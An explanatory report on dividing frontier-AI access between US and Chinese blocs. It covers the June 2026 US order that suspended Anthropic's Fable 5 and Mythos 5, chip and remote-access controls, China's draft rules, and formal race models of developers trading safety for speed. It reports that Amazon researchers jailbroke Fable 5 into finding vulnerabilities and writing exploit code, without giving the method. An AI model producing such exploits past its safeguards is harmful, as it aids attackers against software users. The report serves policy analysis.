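# Dividing access to frontier AI between blocs of countries: effects on the race and on excluded states

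## What it means to divide access to frontier AI

Access to frontier AI is divided when people's country or nationality determines which of the most capable AI models they may use. In the simplest case, American models would serve one group of countries and Chinese models another. Two open questions are whether the companies that build the models would then rush less, and what would happen to countries that neither side served.

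Both questions became practical in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department demanded export licences for two new models from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and the company shut them off worldwide for almost three weeks. By July Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), and in October two Chinese ministries published draft export rules for them. Other countries have few alternatives of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models.

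### How people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models drop out of this class as better ones appear, so a government that wants to regulate it has to define it with numbers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the three alternative tests in China's draft rules of 16 October 2026. A model counts if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or if it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or volume of use. The tests can give different results. By 20 October, four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it.

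A model's weights are the values of its parameters after training, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access, which means customers send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's computers. Most leading Chinese developers have published their weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that a business can run an open-weight model on its own machines and adjust it for its own tasks, though it does not necessarily get the training data.

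Someone with only hosted access to a model can still copy part of what it can do through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation leaves almost no trace, according to a commentary in Caixin Global. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said that companies in both countries distil widely, according to a summary of its statement by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

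An export licence is a government's permission to supply a controlled item to a foreign recipient, who need not be abroad. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the licence requirement of June 2026 also covered foreigners on American soil (Homeland Security News Wire, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). A government can also exempt trusted partners, meaning organisations or states it allows to use a restricted model.

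A producer state is a state that hosts frontier developers, in practice the United States or China. An excluded state is one whose government, firms or citizens cannot get a frontier model that others may use. A state can be excluded from one model but not another. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic was again selling Fable 5 abroad but still limited its more specialised Mythos 5 to approved institutions. A bloc is a producer state together with the states that take its chips and models on agreed terms. The United States has gathered partners in a coalition called Pax Silica, and China has gathered partners in a World AI Cooperation Organisation, though Caixin Global says neither is a settled bloc yet. A swing state is one that deals with both sides and has committed to neither.

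### Four things a state can withhold

A producer state can withhold chips, rented computing power, the use of a model, or the model's weights. In practice, these differ in how much the state can take back from a foreign user who already has access. American controls began with chips, and Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* describes them as "moving up the stack", from chips to infrastructure to AI itself.

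Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance levels, and of the equipment for making them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of these rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but notes that they provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold or to detect when a middleman sends it on through a third country, though they depend on both. The United States can block future shipments, but chips already delivered keep working, even as they fall behind newer ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a grey market is growing faster than enforcement, and recommends controls at several layers on the assumption that buyers will get round any single one.

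A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026) gives the example of a restricted firm that gets comparable computing power by renting capacity in a data centre in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, issued a rule against this (BIS, 2026). The rule regulates the export of the chips rather than the rental contract. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large volumes of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that this includes firms whose ultimate parent company is based there, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is covered. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS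 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer has an American parent company. A data centre operator can easily cut off rented computing power by closing the account, but a tenant that has already trained a model there and copied it out keeps the model.

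Hosted use is even easier to withdraw. The provider can end it within hours, and the customer keeps only the answers it has already received. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a model. It distinguishes three things such an order could target: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary foreign customers of a hosted model, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

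Published weights are at the other extreme. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using their copy or pass it on, and nobody can recall it. The developer or its government can withhold only future versions.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to China's draft rules, explains that the same model may face different rules depending on the layer at which foreigners get access to it. The draft does not restrict foreigners' use of a model through a website or a programming interface, but a developer needs a licence to give the weights to a foreign customer. Installing the model on servers overseas also counts as an export, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports, but the licence may be automatic where the Chinese provider owns the servers. Open-source work would also get automatic licences, and technology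 already in the public domain falls outside the rules. The American order of June 2026 did nearly the opposite, since it mainly affected foreigners' use of models whose weights were never on offer.

### Who does the dividing

States could divide access by agreement. The United States and China might agree, openly or tacitly, to leave certain markets to each other. States can also agree to keep a technology from an outsider, as Western governments did during the Cold War through COCOM, the committee that coordinated their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* describes the two governments' dialogue on AI governance as an "off-ramp" from their contest over models, and any agreement to divide markets would presumably have to come from similar talks.

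A single state can also divide access by order, without anyone else's consent, as in the events of 2026. An order does less than an agreement could, because it binds only the companies within that state's reach. If the United States kept an American model from Indian firms, a Chinese developer could still sell to them, so the order would remove one seller from the Indian market without reserving that market for anyone. To protect its own developers in their home market, a state needs a separate measure against foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering one against Chinese open-weight models.

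Companies also choose where to sell. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), in April 2026, before any government order, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen organisations and the US government test it, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The company's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme. Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights instead, which by ChinaTalk's account lost them revenue but gained them users all over the world. It is not always clear whether a company or a government chose a restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have accepted the government's right to approve who buys their most advanced systems.

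### What the developers are competing for

Competitive pressure is the expected loss to a developer or a state from moving more slowly than its rivals. Suppose, hypothetically, that spending three more months testing a model would raise a company's chance of losing customers worth $5 billion from 20 to 30 per cent. The pressure against the extra testing is then a tenth of $5 billion, or $500 million. The pressure rises with the value of what the company could lose and with how easily a rival can overtake it. According to a leaked 2023 Google memo cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another.

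Developers compete for revenue from selling AI, and that revenue can be divided by territory. Developers that sell in different territories do not lose customers to each other when one is slow to release a new model. The sums at stake across borders are large. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers draw growing revenue from users outside the United States. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that forwards requests to many models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

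The strategic prize is the military and political advantage of having the best AI. Blocs cannot divide this advantage by sharing out countries, because each would still want better AI than the other has. Much American policy has been made with this advantage in mind. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, traces the American chip controls to a fear that China might be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) and use it to gain an advantage. China's commerce ministry also gives security reasons for its proposed export controls. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson named the risk that others could use Chinese AI against defence and core government systems.

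Sales and strength are linked, since revenue helps pay for the computing power behind the next model. Any argument about partition still has to treat them separately, because a partition can determine who sells to whom but not who is stronger.

### Two claims about the race

One claim is that partition makes the race less intense. If a rival may not serve a developer's customers, the developer does not lose them by being late, and the $500 million in the example above no longer affects its decision. Partition may also reduce the number of competitors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for worldwide export controls because they work at the border and can stop unregulated actors from amassing the chips they would need to start training dangerous systems. The leading developer or bloc may also get a longer lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next, and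 could use some of that time for testing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposes the June order, grants that an export control can provide "friction and time" but denies that friction amounts to safety.

The opposing argument is that partition intensifies the race, because the strategic advantage at stake is as large as before and each side sees that the other regards AI as a weapon. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes a loop in which governments treat advanced AI as a contest for survival, and the resulting secrecy and distrust seem to prove them right. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of how American and Chinese researchers have drifted apart, likewise warns that a purely bloc-based approach holds back both trust and the spread of the technology. Countries that fear a cut-off may buy from the other bloc, as Stimson Center's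 *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some to do with Chinese AI. Or they may pay for sovereign AI, which a state can keep using without another state's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit" and cite satellite navigation as a precedent. Because the United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Even the prospect of a restriction may make developers move faster. China's draft exempts whatever is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives Chinese companies a reason to release their largest models quickly, before the rules become final.

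## How a model is closed to a country

Much of what outsiders know about closing a hosted model comes from the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different protections, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. The model that Anthropic held back in April was an earlier one, Mythos Preview.

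On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the models were still running then. Some later accounts place the 90-minute deadline in this letter rather than in the call. That evening Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The requests first failed at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

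The letter told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The licence requirement covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered organisations incorporated outside the United States.

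The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many people use the models without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also come through programming interfaces, companies' internal tools and autonomous agents. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into its software, for example, Anthropic sees the bank's account but not the Canadian analyst using the software. Some of these tools also switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer might be using a controlled model without having chosen it.

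On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access for some users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The secretary could change the list at any time. Applying such a list is much easier than sorting people by nationality, since the provider knows which organisation holds each account. Using a list also meant that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public. Fable 5 stayed closed because the government could not list every member of the public.

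Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. At first, only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners.

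Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks, in over 99 per cent of cases, the technique that had alarmed officials. The change also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for its research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

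Mondaq reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. This is a smaller change, but it could matter more in a future dispute. The June order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which presumably gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, a government could exclude foreigners without hurting its own country's customers.

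### Competing accounts of the cause

Most accounts start with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

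The two sides disagree about what happened next. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says the government had approved Fable 5's release beforehand.

They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report's findings. More than 80 security executives and experts signed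 a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If Anthropic and its supporters are right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could have gained from this jailbreak.

The letter gave as its reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. It was not based on the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion with the company. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist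 Party had access to Mythos (presumably Mythos Preview, going by the dates). A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The administration denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two disputes, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

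In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. They may have reached that view only after the order. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the question, so the Amazon report is the best-supported explanation for the timing, and the claim that Chinese users had exploited the jailbreak is the least supported.

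### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent these "is informed" letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, about particular customers in China. Lawfare notes that a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period for a new regulation. In June the department used such a letter against every foreign customer.

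Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation cited in the letter, 15 CFR 744.22, fits the restriction poorly. The regulation deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, and the letter did not explain how this justified excluding Canadian or Japanese users. The letter also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

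The rule on foreigners inside the United States covers only the "release" of technology, and someone using a hosted model never receives its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The essay argues that if using Fable 5 is not a release, Commerce had no authority to stop foreigners inside the United States from using it.

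The government could argue that access to a model's answers is in effect access to the technology, because users can extract the model's abilities by distillation. The essay replies that the rules on release exclude the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why a similar possibility should count against AI models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to develop a controlled item. That is more plausible, but it would justify blocking certain answers, whereas the letter required a licence for the models themselves.

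On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler answered at the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that these letters did not need one. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June.

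The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can only work where physical chokepoints exist. That is a good argument about software that people can copy, but it seems wrong about hosted models, because the provider's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic removed every user from its servers in an evening.

### Other instruments

An emergency letter is the fastest of the legal instruments that have affected access to frontier AI since 2024. The others differ in who decides and how they can fail.

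| Instrument | Who decides | Who loses access | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules on regions and ownership | The developer | Users in unsupported countries and firms with owners there | Immediate for accounts it can identify | Users can hide their location or owner |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Commerce secretary | All foreign persons, later everyone not on a list | Hours | Doubtful legal basis; no way to sort users by nationality |
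| Trusted-partner list | White House | Anyone not on the list, including Americans | Before a model's release | Unclear criteria; lapses once a model is on general release |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Commerce Department | Countries, according to tier | Months | The next administration never enforced it |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Commerce Department, directed by the Treasury and National Security Council | Companies based in China and other restricted countries | Immediate for new chips, 90 days for existing services | Disputed authority; sellers must know who the tenants are |
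| China's draft export rules, October 2026 | Chinese ministries | Foreign recipients of model weights | Not yet in force | Weights already published are beyond recall |

### Company rules

Developers were excluding countries before governments told them to. In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China and other countries outside its supported regions that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. A Chinese company can easily get around a rule based on location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic addressed this in September 2025 by barring any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever the company operates.

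Rules like these need no statute, and a developer can enforce them by closing accounts. But it has to find out who is behind each account, and it loses revenue whenever a careful check leads it to refuse a customer. The case of the telecom company that lost its access to Mythos shows that identifying users is difficult even in a programme with a few dozen hand-picked members. Axios notes that Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries before the June order. If those controls worked, the people the order newly shut out were mostly in countries friendly to the United States or neutral, or were foreigners living in America.

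### The trusted-partner list

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that took a much softer approach. Under its voluntary terms, developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access. Trump had earlier delayed the order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the final version as slimmed down, with an explicit bar on mandatory licensing.

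The June shutdown made refusing look riskier. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not consider the process quite optimal.

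By July the government was also deciding who the partners were. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed government approval. The White House still called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and reports that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

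Under an ordinary export control, the government has to name the buyers it objects to, and everyone else can buy. The trusted-partner programme gives nobody access until the government agrees to list them, so a foreign hospital or bank can miss out simply because no official has considered it. If the model later goes on general release, the hospital gets access some weeks or months late. The exclusion can continue indefinitely for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not sell to the public.

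### Controls on weights and computing power

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to divide access to AI by country. It sorted countries into three tiers for the purchase of advanced chips. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, which capped how much computing power each could import. The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that China's draft rules now use, but exempted open-weight models.

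None of this had any practical effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and from partner countries. The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster explains. The department, which had claimed power over the mere use of a model in June, therefore has no standing rule for the weights themselves and would have to act by letter again.

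The same document that removed the Diffusion Rule introduced the rule on remote access to chips. It applies once a data centre provides Chinese or other restricted companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying how many trillion operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

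That is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. If each H100 does 400 trillion operations per second in practice, a reasonable figure for training, 750 of them would need more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that both governments have used to define a frontier model. So the rule also covers tenants who only want to run models or train much smaller ones. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies ship more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence.

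The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule binds data centre operators as well as exporters, including those running American companies' data centres abroad. If a foreign operator will not or cannot give enough information about its customers to show that it complies, the exporter is treated as knowing about a violation. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which a Chinese online shop might use, but not systems that generate new content.

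BIS requires licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, whoever the tenant is, because it sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with prohibited users. It may add more countries. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, so an American firm can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one.

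The rule has at least two weaknesses. First, BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies get at one data centre, or at several that work as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could presumably stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although it would struggle to use them together for one large training run. Second, the rule's legal basis is weak. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service and not an export, and it had lobbied for a bill to give it authority over such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

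### What Beijing has planned

China began discussing restrictions at about the time of the Anthropic shutdown. In July, Reuters reported, in a story carried by Business Standard and based on three people familiar with the talks, that the authorities had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The talks concerned models that the companies had not yet released. At that point there was no decision or timetable.

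The draft rules of October were the first published result. They are narrower than the July report suggested, because they restrict the transfer of weights but not hosted access. A Brazilian company could still pay for hosted access to a Chinese model, but it might have to wait for a Chinese official's approval to run the next large model on its own servers. The rules were still a draft in late October 2026, and no later adoption is known.

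## What models of races predict when access is divided

Whether dividing access to frontier AI makes developers hurry less depends on how they respond to one another, which economists and political scientists study with formal models of technology races. Most of these models have a single prize and no national borders, so they don't represent divided access directly. But they show how the danger changes with the number of competitors, how bad it is to lose, how far apart rivals are and what rivals know about each other, and dividing access could change all four.

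### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

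A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The easiest case to solve is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain is no bigger than the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity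 raise this chance, while a larger μ lowers it because differences in ability then outweigh anything a team can gain by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows only its own takes more precautions the more capable it is. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. At that level the second team no longer gains by taking extra risks to overtake. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

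| What the teams know | Four teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 60% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 61% | 42% |

In this example, risk generally rises with the number of teams and with what they know. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is very large, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 8, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with four. When both enmity and μ are low, the risk can also be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. Lower enmity never raises the risk.

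### What a partition would change in this model

The effect of a partition on n, the number of competitors, depends on what developers are competing for. If they are competing for customers, the partition removes foreign labs from each market, and n falls. If they are competing to build the first AI powerful enough to change the balance of power, labs on both sides remain in the race, and n stays the same. In that case, n falls only if the partition forces a competitor out, for example by denying it chips, and rises if excluded states start their own programmes.

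Dividing access also affects commercial and military enmity differently. In the race for the commercial prize, enmity (e) falls towards zero between labs that may not sell in each other's markets. But states also fear their rivals' military power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. With ψ = 1, a country is no more secure if both advance by the same amount, and it becomes less secure if it pauses alone. Dividing the customers leaves ψ unchanged, or raises it if the excluded side takes the exclusion as a hostile act.

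A partition would probably also reduce what each side knows about the other, since developers who can't use a rival's best models have to guess how good they are. In the table, moving from public to private knowledge lowers the risk, though only slightly with four teams. The value of μ depends on the technology, and a partition wouldn't change it.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging projects. Dividing access does more or less the opposite of all three, so in their model the case for it has to depend on fewer competitors and lower stakes in each market.

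### When a longer lead is dangerous

A partition that denies the other side chips or models may also lengthen the leader's lead. In the public-information version of the Armstrong model, this always helps, because the leader can use its lead to take precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that a longer lead can also do harm, because the state that has fallen behind may start to take greater risks.

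In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it at any time. There are three levels of knowledge, and deployment is free of risk only at the highest. Below that level, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

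If both states are at the middle level, each can use a weaker version that it understands fairly well. A state still at the lowest level cannot do this, because even its weakest version is at the limit of what it knows. It will use that version anyway if it badly wants to avoid losing and the version has a decent chance of working. In that case, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie, and the leader may take more risks too. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits and the gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues prove this for a limited range of conditions and find similar results in variants of the model with three or more racers.

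For chip controls, this means that moderate success could be worse than either failure or complete success. China would have no reason to gamble if it couldn't build competitive models at all, but it would be close to the dangerous case if it were a year behind, could still build useful military AI and saw the controls as an attempt to keep it down. Stafford and colleagues warn against general advice to widen or narrow gaps between great powers, and think that reducing enmity may do more good.

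In some models of races, making a dangerous technology a little safer can raise the overall risk, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have held back. This complicates a common objection to partition, that it stops the two sides from sharing safety research. Sharing small safety improvements can do harm when enmity is low, but is more likely to help when enmity is high, because states are then already willing to deploy their most powerful systems. A hostile partition would therefore cut off the exchange of safety research when it was most useful.

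The leader may not use a longer lead for safety either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low enough, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A more cautious equilibrium remains, in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while a follower that is strictly behind keeps racing. A longer lead lets the leader pause for longer but does not slow the follower.

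Their model also suggests how protected markets could backfire. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Two equally advanced firms at the edge of what is safe are better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever only if the hazard from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With illustrative values of 6 per cent a year for α, 4 per cent for β and one half for g, the hazard has to be at least 1 per cent a year. If a partition reduced β to zero and left α unchanged, that minimum would rise to 3 per cent, because each firm would keep all the growth that racing brought it. Partition makes the condition easier to meet only if it lowers α by more than β, for instance by depriving each firm of much of the foreign demand that its own progress would have created.

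### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states again trade safety for performance, but a better performance only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. A slightly better performance almost guarantees victory in a highly decisive race, while a state that is well behind can still win when decisiveness is low.

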